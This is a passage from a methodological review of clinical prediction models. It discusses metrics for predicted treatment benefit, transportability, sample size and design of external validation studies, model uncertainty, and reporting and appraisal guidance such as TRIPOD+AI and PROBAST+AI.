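These averages are probably too high, because when a study reported several models for an outcome, the reviewers took the best-performing one. The averages also cover very different outcomes, from remission to employment and crime. Only 11 of the 28 studies in the full review reported calibration, and only two had both a low risk of bias and little concern about applicability.

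### Discrimination for benefit

Researchers testing a model that predicts benefit cannot see each patient's outcome both with and without treatment, so they need a substitute. *The proposed 'concordance-statistic for benefit' provided a useful metric* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2018) matches each treated patient in a trial with a similar untreated one. The observed benefit of a pair is +1 if only the untreated patient had the bad outcome, −1 if only the treated patient had it, and 0 if their outcomes were the same. The pair's predicted benefit is the average of the two patients' predictions. The concordance statistic for benefit (c-for-benefit) is the probability that, of two pairs with different observed benefits, the one with the larger observed benefit also has the larger predicted benefit.

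| Pair | Predicted benefit | Untreated patient | Treated patient | Observed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 points | Survived | Survived | 0 |
| B | 8 points | Died | Survived | +1 |
| C | 5 points | Died | Died | 0 |
| D | 2 points | Survived | Died | −1 |

These pairs can be compared two at a time in six ways. A and C have the same observed benefit, so that comparison does not count. The model wrongly ranks A above B and gets the other four comparisons right, so the c-for-benefit is 4/5 = 0.80.

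Real c-for-benefit values are much lower. The SYNTAX score II predicts a patient's four-year risk of death after bypass surgery and after a less invasive procedure to open the arteries. Van Klaveren and colleagues compared it with a model in which the choice of procedure had the same relative effect in everyone. The c-statistics were almost equal, at 0.725 and 0.719, but the c-for-benefit was 0.590 for the SYNTAX score II and 0.552 for the simpler model.

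Efthimiou and colleagues used data from a trial of 1,032 people whose depression had not remitted on sertraline and who were randomly assigned to add mirtazapine or switch to it. A logistic regression predicted remission with a c-statistic of 0.77, but its c-for-benefit was 0.51 or 0.50, depending on the matching method. The model could predict remission but not which of the two options would suit a patient better.

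Critics object to matching patients on predicted benefit because patients with the same predicted benefit can have very different risks. For example, treatment might lower one patient's risk from 10% to 5% and another's from 60% to 55%, a benefit of 5 percentage points for each. If only the low-risk patient were treated, the expected difference between them would be 55 points, only 5 of which are due to treatment. Hoogland and colleagues show that such mismatches tend to pull the c-for-benefit towards 0.5. Matching on patient characteristics instead avoids the problem in principle, but close matches are hard to find when there are many characteristics.

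Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023) object in *Methodological concerns about "concordance-statistic for benefit" as a measure of discrimination* that even the best possible model can have a c-for-benefit below 0.5. In their example, surgery helps 74% of patients with low-grade tumours and harms 25%, a net benefit of 49 points. It helps 68% of those with high-grade tumours and harms 14%, a net benefit of 54 points. The best model ranks the high-grade patients first because their net benefit is larger. But low-grade patients are more likely to be helped, so when one patient from each group is compared, the low-grade patient more often has the better result. The best model's c-for-benefit is therefore 0.491. In most of the cases Xia and colleagues found, the c-for-benefit was only slightly below 0.5, so the flaw matters most when groups have similar benefits.

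The c-for-benefit also depends on how often the same person would do well, or badly, under both treatments, which no ordinary trial can measure. Hoogland and colleagues propose a model-based version that needs no matching and was the most accurate in most of their simulations. It has the same problem, because it multiplies a patient's risks under the two treatments as if the two outcomes were independent.

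Xia and colleagues prefer the concentration of benefit, which *Evaluating treatment benefit predictors using observational data* (2025) defines by comparing two ways of choosing one patient from a random pair:

concentration of benefit = 1 − average benefit if chance decides whom to treat / average benefit if the model decides

Suppose half of patients benefit by 2 points and half by 8, and the model ranks them correctly. If only one of two randomly selected patients can be treated, choosing between them by chance gives an average benefit of 5 points. Choosing by the model gives 2 points when both are in the low-benefit group, which happens a quarter of the time, and 8 points otherwise, so the average is 6.5. The concentration of benefit is 1 − 5/6.5 = 0.23. This index is hard to interpret when the average benefit is close to zero, because it then approaches 1 even if the model adds little.

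### Calibration for benefit

Calibration for benefit is the agreement between predicted and actual benefit. The simplest check sorts the patients of a trial into groups by predicted benefit and compares the outcomes of treated and untreated patients in each group. The comparison is fair because the prediction uses only characteristics recorded before treatment, so each group is a small randomised trial.

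Comparing predicted with observed benefit requires large groups. Suppose a model predicts that treatment will lower the risk of death by 10 percentage points in a group of 200 patients, half of them treated. If 20 of the 100 treated patients and 26 of the 100 untreated patients die, the observed benefit is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 18 points. These data are compatible with the predicted benefit, with no benefit and with harm.

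Efthimiou and colleagues also describe a regression that uses all the patients at once:

log-odds of the outcome = b₀ + b₁ × predicted log-odds without treatment + b₂ × predicted treatment effect (for treated patients only)

The treatment effect here is on the log-odds scale, and b₂ is the calibration slope for benefit, which researchers interpret in the same way as the ordinary calibration slope.

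In the depression trial, the slope for the logistic regression model depended heavily on how the researchers estimated it. It was −0.52 when they formed five groups by predicted benefit, 0.40 when they used the regression method, and 1.87 when they formed five groups of patients with similar characteristics. A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that the model's predictions were, respectively, the wrong way round, too extreme or too cautious. Efthimiou and colleagues suggest that some of these estimates may be more useful for comparing models than for judging one model on its own.

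*Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* (2023) uses matched pairs and reports the average and the 90th percentile of the gap between predicted and observed effects. These measures show how large the errors are, but the method requires the two patients in a pair to have the same risk without treatment.

### Outcomes under a treatment policy

A model may misjudge the size of the benefit and still recommend the right treatment. Researchers can therefore ask what would happen if doctors followed its recommendations. A randomised trial can answer this without a new experiment, because some patients received, by chance, the treatment that the model would have recommended. Efthimiou and colleagues compare their outcomes with those of patients who received the opposite treatment:

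population benefit = average outcome when treatment and recommendation agree − average outcome when they disagree

The result depends on what the researchers compare the policy with. In the depression trial, 36% of patients who added mirtazapine recovered, compared with 31% of those who switched. A second model, which combined many small decision trees, gave these results:

| Following the model, compared with | Extra remissions per 100 patients | 95% confidence interval |
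|---|---|---|
| Doing the opposite of what it recommends | 6.3 | 1.2 to 11.2 |
| Switching everyone to mirtazapine | 5.2 | 0.6 to 9.7 |
| Adding mirtazapine for everyone | 0.5 | −3.0 to 3.9 |

The last row gives the relevant comparison, since adding mirtazapine for everyone is the better of the two simple policies. The model hardly improved on that policy, and the logistic regression did worse than it. The first row makes the model look valuable, but it compares following the model with doing the opposite, which no doctor would do deliberately.

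Population benefit ignores side effects and costs unless researchers set a minimum benefit for treatment. Net benefit accounts for them by subtracting the harm of treatment multiplied by the share of patients treated. Suppose treating everyone prevents 5 deaths per 100 patients, while following a model prevents 4 and treats only 40 patients. If patients consider 20 treatments as bad as one death, treating everyone has a net benefit of 5 − 100/20 = 0 per 100 patients and following the model has a net benefit of 4 − 40/20 = 2, so the model is better even though it prevents fewer deaths.

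These figures describe the trial population, and even a correct model can add little in a clinic where almost every patient would benefit from the treatment.

### What must hold for predicted benefit to carry over

A predicted benefit is the difference between a patient's predicted risks with and without treatment, so it can be wrong in a new setting if either risk is wrong. The treatment also has to be the same in both settings. If surgeons at another hospital have more complications, surgery benefits patients there less on average, and the model's predictions won't reflect this.

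Benefit also depends on effect modifiers, the characteristics that change how much a treatment helps. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of relapse by 10 points in people with a certain gene variant and does nothing for anyone else. If half of the patients in a trial have the variant, a model developed there without it predicts a benefit of 5 points for everyone. In a clinic where 20% have the variant, the average benefit is 2 points, but the model still predicts 5. A model that includes the variant predicts correctly in both places. As in the general theory of transporting treatment effects, predictions of benefit remain accurate in a different mix of patients if the model includes the characteristics that modify the effect.

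Whether a characteristic modifies the effect depends on the scale. Suppose that in a trial, treatment lowers the risk of death from 20% to 10%. The benefit is an absolute reduction of 10 points, a halving of the risk, and an odds ratio of 0.44. In a clinic where the risk without treatment is 40%, these three descriptions lead to different predictions:

| What stays the same | Risk with treatment in the clinic | Benefit |
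|---|---|---|
| The absolute reduction | 30% | 10 points |
| The relative risk | 20% | 20 points |
| The odds ratio | 23% | 17 points |

The trial's overall result fits all three rows equally well, so the developer has to assume one of them or estimate how the effect varies with risk. Logistic regression without interactions assumes a constant odds ratio.

Doctors usually find absolute benefits easier to use, but Hoogland and colleagues point out that these can vary between patients for two reasons. Patients may respond differently to the treatment, or they may differ only in their baseline risk. With a constant odds ratio of 0.44, a patient with a 5% risk gains about 3 percentage points and a patient with a 40% risk gains 17, so a model can rank patients by benefit from baseline risk alone. Its c-for-benefit would fall in a clinic where everyone has a similar risk, even though the odds ratio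 is the same there.

If the treatment's odds ratio is stable, a hospital has to correct only the model's predictions of risk without treatment. Suppose that the model predicts a 40% risk without treatment for a group whose real risk is 20%. The real benefit of treatment is then 10 percentage points, not the predicted 17, and a new intercept would correct both the risk and the benefit. But the hospital can estimate that intercept only from untreated patients, and its doctors may have left them untreated because they were healthier than other patients or too frail for treatment. Efthimiou and colleagues note that methods for assessing predicted benefit can be used on routine patient records only if researchers adjust properly for such differences.

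If the odds ratio itself differs, the hospital needs outcomes from comparable treated and untreated patients. Hoogland and colleagues simulated this case by building models in one population and testing them on 1,000 patients from another, where both the average treatment effect and the effect modifiers differed. Their calibration measures detected the problem on average, but in any single test the estimated calibration slope was typically off by about 0.2, even after they excluded the most extreme tenth of the results.

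## How the definition changes the design of a validation study

A hypothetical model estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of leaving intensive care. Its developers used records from five hospitals in one region, and a hospital abroad is considering using it. About 800 patients a year leave that hospital's intensive care unit alive, and its doctors would send a nurse to everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or higher.

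The right validation study depends on which definition the researchers use. They may want accuracy in different but related patients (the clinical definition), maintained performance in a target population, a stable relation between predictors and outcome, little variation in performance across settings, or validity for one place and use (targeted validation).

| | Clinical | Target population | Stable relation | Spread across settings | Targeted validation |
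|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the unchanged model accurate in different but related patients? | Would the model keep its performance in the patients abroad? | Do patients with the same characteristics have the same risk abroad? | How much does performance vary between hospitals? | Does the model help this hospital choose whom the nurse visits? |
| Data | Predictors and deaths from the hospital abroad, ideally also from other varied places | Predictors and deaths from the five hospitals, predictors only from abroad | Predictors and deaths from both, with records of how staff measured them | Predictors and deaths from at least 10 hospitals | Predictors and deaths from a representative sample of this hospital's recent patients |
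| Quantity estimated | Performance of the published model in the new sample | Performance in the target population, by weighting | Gap between predicted and real risk for each kind of patient | Average performance and its standard deviation between hospitals | Performance in this hospital at the threshold in use |
| Measures | c-statistic, calibration | Weighted Brier score and c-statistic | Calibration within groups of similar patients, gap to a locally trained model | Prediction intervals, chance of meeting a standard | Net benefit at 10%, calibration near 10% |
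| Success | Accuracy reaches a level set in advance | Performance is about the same as in the five hospitals | Gaps are no larger than chance would produce | The average is good and the prediction interval is narrow | Net benefit is higher than for visiting everyone or no one |
| Permitted claim | The model was accurate in one more population | The model will perform this well abroad if similar patients have the same risk in both places | The predicted risks hold for the kinds of patients found in both datasets | A similar hospital can expect performance in this range | The model is useful in this hospital, for this decision, at present |

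### One set of results and five verdicts

The designs conflict most over what counts as success. Suppose the hospital abroad has so much data that chance plays no part, and the model gives every patient one of only three risks, all exactly right in both places. The patients abroad are more alike, with fewer at very low or very high risk.

| | Five hospitals | Hospital abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a predicted risk of 2% | 70% | 50% |
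| Patients with a predicted risk of 6% | 20% | 46% |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 25% | 10% | 4% |
| Patients who die | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| c-statistic | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Net benefit at the 10% threshold | 0.017 | 0.007 |

Each group dies at the predicted rate, so the relation between predictors and outcome is stable. Out of 1,000 patients, the nurse would visit 40, of whom 10 die within 30 days. The model also passes the targeted test, because its net benefit of 0.007 is higher than that of visiting nobody (0) or everyone (−0.058).

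The other three verdicts are less clear. In the target population, the model has kept its Brier score but not its c-statistic, so the answer depends on the measure. Under the clinical definition, calibration is perfect but discrimination is worse, and a validator who had required a c-statistic of 0.70 would reject the model. The spread cannot be estimated from one new hospital, but the original hospitals provide some information about it. Suppose that leaving out each in turn gives an average c-statistic of 0.76, with a standard error of 0.012 and a between-hospital standard deviation of 0.02. The prediction interval is then 0.76 ± 3.18 × √(0.02² + 0.012²), or 0.69 to 0.83. The c-statistic abroad is at the edge of this interval, which applies only to hospitals like the original five.

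A model can also remain useful for decisions when some of its predicted risks are wrong. Suppose better ward care abroad lowers the highest group's real risk from 25% to 15%, while the predictions for the other two groups are still correct. The relation between predictors and outcome has changed, and a doctor who told a family that the risk was 25% would be wrong. But these patients are still above the threshold, so the nurse should still visit them, and the net benefit is positive, at 0.002. The observed/expected ratio is 0.92, so a validator who looked only at the totals might not notice the error.

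### Which data the hospital has to collect

Under the target-population approach, the hospital abroad can estimate the model's performance before following up any of its own patients. Weighting the three groups in the five hospitals by the ratios of the shares (0.71, 2.3 and 0.4) gives the c-statistic of 0.69. But in the example with better ward care, similar patients have different risks in the two places, and the calculation would still give a net benefit of 0.007 when the true figure is 0.002. Weighting can therefore rule out, without follow-up, a model that would be useless even if its predicted risks were correct, but a good result still has to be checked against observed deaths.

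Data from a third country would be useful for the clinical and spread designs but add little to a targeted validation, so a researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between these aims.

To test whether the relation is stable, researchers also need to know how staff collected the data. Pike concludes that intensive-care models may carry over to new patients but not to new measurement practices, and he wants validators to consider both. He suggests comparing hospitals whose monitoring practices differ in documented ways. In the invented case, the validator would record how often each hospital measures blood pressure and takes blood samples.

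Under Azizmalayeri and colleagues' framework, the validator would weight the foreign patients only if the five original hospitals wanted to test the model for their own use.

### How many patients a validation needs

A real hospital abroad would have 800 patients a year, of whom about 38 die. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) show how misleading a small study can be. They simulated 100 validations, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19. The model's predicted risks were correct by design, yet among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the calibration curves gave observed risks from 0 to about 30%.

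Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, supported the rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome, but ideally wanted 200 or more. Riley and colleagues object that the right number also depends on the model and on how varied the patients are. They ask researchers to choose an acceptable width for the 95% confidence interval of each measure, calculate the sample size for each, and take the largest. The width is 2 × 1.96 × the standard error (SE), except that for the observed/expected ratio researchers first calculate the interval on the log scale. In these formulas N is the number of patients, φ is the outcome frequency and c is the c-statistic:

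SE of log(O/E) = √[(1 − φ) / (N × φ)]

SE of c = √{c(1 − c) × [1 + (N/2 − 1) × ((1 − c)/(2 − c) + c/(1 + c))] / [N² × φ(1 − φ)]}

SE of the calibration slope = 1 / √(N × V)

V measures how varied the patients are. It is the average across patients of p(1 − p) multiplied by the squared distance of the linear predictor from its mean, where p is the patient's risk and the mean is weighted by p(1 − p). Riley and colleagues had to find N for the c-statistic by repeated numerical approximation, but *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) shows how to calculate it directly.

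Riley and colleagues applied these formulas to the covid-19 model. The last column applies the same formulas and targets to the invented hospital abroad.

| Measure | Target width of the interval | Covid-19 model, 43% deteriorate | Intensive care model abroad, 4.8% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E | 0.22 | 423 patients, 182 events | 6,378 patients, 304 deaths |
| c-statistic | 0.1 | 347 patients, 149 events | 2,340 patients, 111 deaths |
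| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 patients, 408 events | 5,143 patients, 245 deaths |

The hospital would need almost eight years to collect 6,378 patients. That target may be too strict, because a relative error of 11% is about 5 percentage points when 43% of patients have the outcome but only half a point when 4.8% do. If the hospital accepted an interval for O/E from 0.8 to 1.25, which is an error of about one point, it would need 1,544 patients.

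Estimating the slope requires a large sample because the patients abroad are so alike. If they had the same mix as patients at the five original hospitals, the number needed would fall from 5,143 to 2,681, even though the death rate is almost the same in both groups. Riley and colleagues also found that a narrower case mix raised the number of patients needed for the covid-19 model. They suggest a pilot study if nobody knows how the predicted risks will be distributed.

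The target for the calibration slope is hard to justify on its own, so Riley and colleagues recommend simulating many calibration curves at the planned sample size and checking whether they vary too much near the thresholds doctors use. In the covid-19 example, narrowing the target from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the required sample from 949 to 2,137 patients but made the curves only slightly more consistent.

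### Enough data for a decision

Estimating net benefit can require far fewer patients. For the covid-19 model, Riley and colleagues calculated that they needed 38 patients at a threshold of 10% and 407 at a threshold of 30%, targeting a confidence interval width of 0.2 for net benefit divided by the outcome frequency.

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, doubt that a narrow interval is the right goal for net benefit. A hospital has to choose between using the model, treating everyone and treating no one, so they calculate the chance that a study of a given size will identify the best of the three. In the invented case, if the true net benefit is 0.007, a study of one year's 800 patients has about a 97% chance of showing that using the model is better than visiting nobody. If it is 0.002,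 as in the example with better ward care, the chance is only about 75%, but a wrong choice would then matter little because the two policies are almost equally good.

In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) calculate the expected gain in net benefit from a validation study of a given size. Their calculation combines the chance of a wrong choice with the net benefit that choice would lose.

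The 2025 paper also drops the assumption that researchers know in advance how well the model performs, since the study is meant to find that out. Sadatsafavi and colleagues draw 10,000 plausible sets of performance values from earlier evidence and simulate a validation study for each. Their example is the same covid-19 model, which its developers built and tested on eight British regions before they validated it in London. For a planned study in London, a 90% chance of meeting the slope target requires 1,181 patients, while a 90% chance of choosing the best policy at a 20% threshold requires 306. They settle on 522, which meets every target except the one for the slope, because increasing the sample to 1,181 would add only 8.8% to the expected gain in net benefit.

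This argument holds if the hospital will use the model only to make one decision at one threshold. A hospital that also tells patients their risks needs good calibration over the whole range of predicted risks, and 522 patients may be too few to assess that.

### More patients or more hospitals

The covid-19 example also shows why having many patients does not make up for having few settings. The developers had data on 70,349 patients, of whom 30,316 deteriorated, but from only eight regions. The published intervals were for the average region, so Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculated the intervals for a new one. The interval for average calibration, for which 0 is ideal, was −0.12 to 0.09 for the average region and −0.25 to 0.24 for a new region. The c-statistic varied so little between regions that its interval hardly changed.

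The trade-off is easiest to see with a fixed number of patients. If K hospitals each supply the same number, the average c-statistic has this standard error:

SE of the average = √[(τ² + s²) / K]

Here τ is again the true standard deviation between hospitals, and s is the standard error within one hospital. The table compares three ways to collect 10,000 patients for the intensive care model, assuming a τ of 0.04, an average c-statistic of 0.76 and a death rate of 5%.

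| Design | SE within each hospital | SE of the average | SE for a hospital that supplied no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hospital with 10,000 patients | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| 5 hospitals with 2,000 each | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| 20 hospitals with 500 each | 0.049 | 0.014 | 0.042 |

Twenty small samples from different hospitals estimate average performance much better than one large sample from a single hospital. They also allow an estimate of τ, the spread of performance across hospitals, which one hospital cannot provide. The twenty-hospital design is therefore clearly the best for a researcher who defines generalisability by that spread.

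For the hospital abroad, the relevant column is the last one. It can never fall below 0.04, however many hospitals take part, because the model's true c-statistic varies that much between hospitals. A year's data from the hospital's own 800 patients would give a standard error of 0.039, so they would provide about as much information about the model's c-statistic there as unlimited data from elsewhere.

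Combining the 20 hospitals with the local sample would reduce the standard error to about 0.029, provided the hospital abroad resembles the other 20. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that validators usually discard the earlier evidence once they have their own data. In the covid-19 example, the evidence from the eight regions on outcome frequency alone was equivalent to 281 extra patients.

### Uncertainty due to the model itself

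All these calculations treat the model as fixed. But its developers would have estimated different coefficients from a different sample of patients. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, include this in the uncertainty of a validation result:

total variance = variance due to the model + variance due to the validation sample

The researchers draw 5,000 alternative sets of coefficients that are compatible with the development data and apply each version of the model to the same validation patients. The variance of the 5,000 results is the part of the total variance due to the model. The ordinary sampling variance, averaged over the versions, is the part due to the validation sample.

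They tested this with data from GUSTO, a large trial of treatments for heart attack. They developed a model to predict death within 30 days on 1,231 patients from a region outside the United States, 99 of whom died, and validated it on 1,717 patients from an American region, 95 of whom died. The table shows net benefit as the gain over the better default policy.

| Measure | Estimate | Usual 95% interval | Interval with model uncertainty | Share of variance due to the model |
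|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.055 | 12% |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.015 | 0.006 to 0.024 | 0.005 to 0.025 | 26% |
| c-statistic | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 36% |
| Net benefit at 2% | 0.0010 | −0.0005 to 0.0027 | −0.0013 to 0.0033 | 58% |
| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 | 78% |

A larger validation sample would therefore make the Brier score much more certain but would help less with the slope. Even with unlimited validation patients, the wider interval for the slope would run from about 0.72 to 1.54. To narrow it further, researchers would have to develop the model on more patients.

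These shares depend on the sizes of the two samples. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also split the whole trial of 40,830 patients into random halves and varied how much of each half they used. When the two samples were the same size, most of the uncertainty in the Brier score, c-statistic and net benefit came from the validation sample. For calibration, the two samples contributed about equally.

Whether a reader needs the wider interval depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to install one published equation can use the ordinary interval, because it will never use the other versions. A national guideline committee may prefer the wider one, since developers often revise successful models and the next version could perform differently. The wider interval still omits some sources of uncertainty, such as the choice of predictors. Validators also need to know how uncertain the coefficients are,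 but many developers do not report this.

### What reporting and appraisal guidance assumes

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item reporting checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model using regression or machine learning. It replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. Several items correspond to a definition of generalisability.

| Item | What researchers report | Definition it fits |
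|---|---|---|
| 3b | Target population, purpose and intended users | Targeted validation |
| 5a | Sources of the data and how representative they are | Target population |
| 16 and 20c | Differences between development and evaluation data | Clinical |
| 12d and 23b | Variation in performance between hospitals or countries | Spread across settings |

The checklist has no item on whether patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in both datasets, although calibration results give some evidence about this. Authors need to report variation between hospitals only if they examined it, so the developers of the intensive care model could follow the checklist and leave out the differences between their five hospitals. Two further items call for a discussion of generalisability, but the glossary does not define the word, so two papers could both comply while using it in different senses.

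A reporting checklist also does not assess the quality of a study. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool that does. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied the tool, it has 34 questions about quality and risk of bias, 16 on development and 18 on evaluation. It also has six items on applicability, which is how well a study's patients, predictors and outcome match the reviewer's own question. Assessing applicability is close to targeted validation. A study in the five original hospitals could have a low risk of bias and still raise concerns about applicability for a reviewer in the hospital abroad.

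GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, comes closest to the definition based on spread, because it rates a whole body of validation studies. For calibration, reviewers first decide what counts as satisfactory performance and whether they are rating their certainty that the model meets that standard or that it fails to. How far the results differ between studies is critical to this decision. For discrimination, *GRADE concept paper 8* (Schunemann, 2024) rejects arbitrary cut-offs for the c-statistic and suggests comparing the model with chance, with clinicians' intuition and with another model for the same outcome. The last two comparisons link the rating to the choice a hospital faces.

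Regulators also start from intended use. In 2021 the American, Canadian and British medical-device regulators published ten principles for machine learning, including that study participants and datasets should represent the intended patients. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that take account of the geographical and functional setting of the intended use. By either standard, data from the five hospitals alone would be weak support for using the intensive care model abroad.

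*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) introduces a scoring system for comparing how fully researchers in different medical fields report their models.

### Labels that claim too much

Many papers describe a model as "validated" or "externally validated" without saying where, when or for what use. Collins and colleagues call this unhelpful and arguably misleading, because readers may take the label as approval for clinical use even if the model performed badly. Some developers split one dataset at random and call the second part "independent", although both parts come from the same source. The label also covers tests of very different difficulty. Binuya and colleagues found that some guidance papers describe a test on later patients as a weak form of external validation, and that there is no consensus on how many validations are enough.

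The covid-19 model shows that a model can need another validation even after it has performed well in a new region. Its developers tested it on 8,239 patients in London, where it had a c-statistic of 0.77, a calibration slope of 0.96 and a calibration-in-the-large of 0. Many readers would call the model externally validated because of these excellent results, but the study showed only that it worked in another region during the same phase of the pandemic. Vaccines and new treatments have since changed the patients and their risks, and Riley and colleagues say that the model needs another validation.

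The Baltimore bowel cancer model in the study by Bertsimas and colleagues could also have earned the label on two continents, although it failed in Graz. A hospital can learn more from how similar its patients are to the development cohort than from the label. When Bertsimas and colleagues compared the models available to each hospital, models from more similar cohorts had lower calibration errors, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone.

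In neurosurgery, a model's validation label appears to have little relation to its reported performance. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reviews 1,063 studies. The average c-statistic was 0.86 across the 451 studies that reported one, and also 0.86 across the 241 that tested their models on external or later patients. Ghimire and colleagues conclude that weak studies do not explain the high average. One possible explanation is that many of the external tests were easy because their patients were much like those in the development data. The 95% prediction interval for the c-statistic in a new setting was 0.68 to 0.94. Only 51 of the 1,063 studies combined prospective data with external or temporal validation, and Ghimire and colleagues rated 82% of those as having a high risk of bias. Only two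 studies aimed solely to test an existing model.
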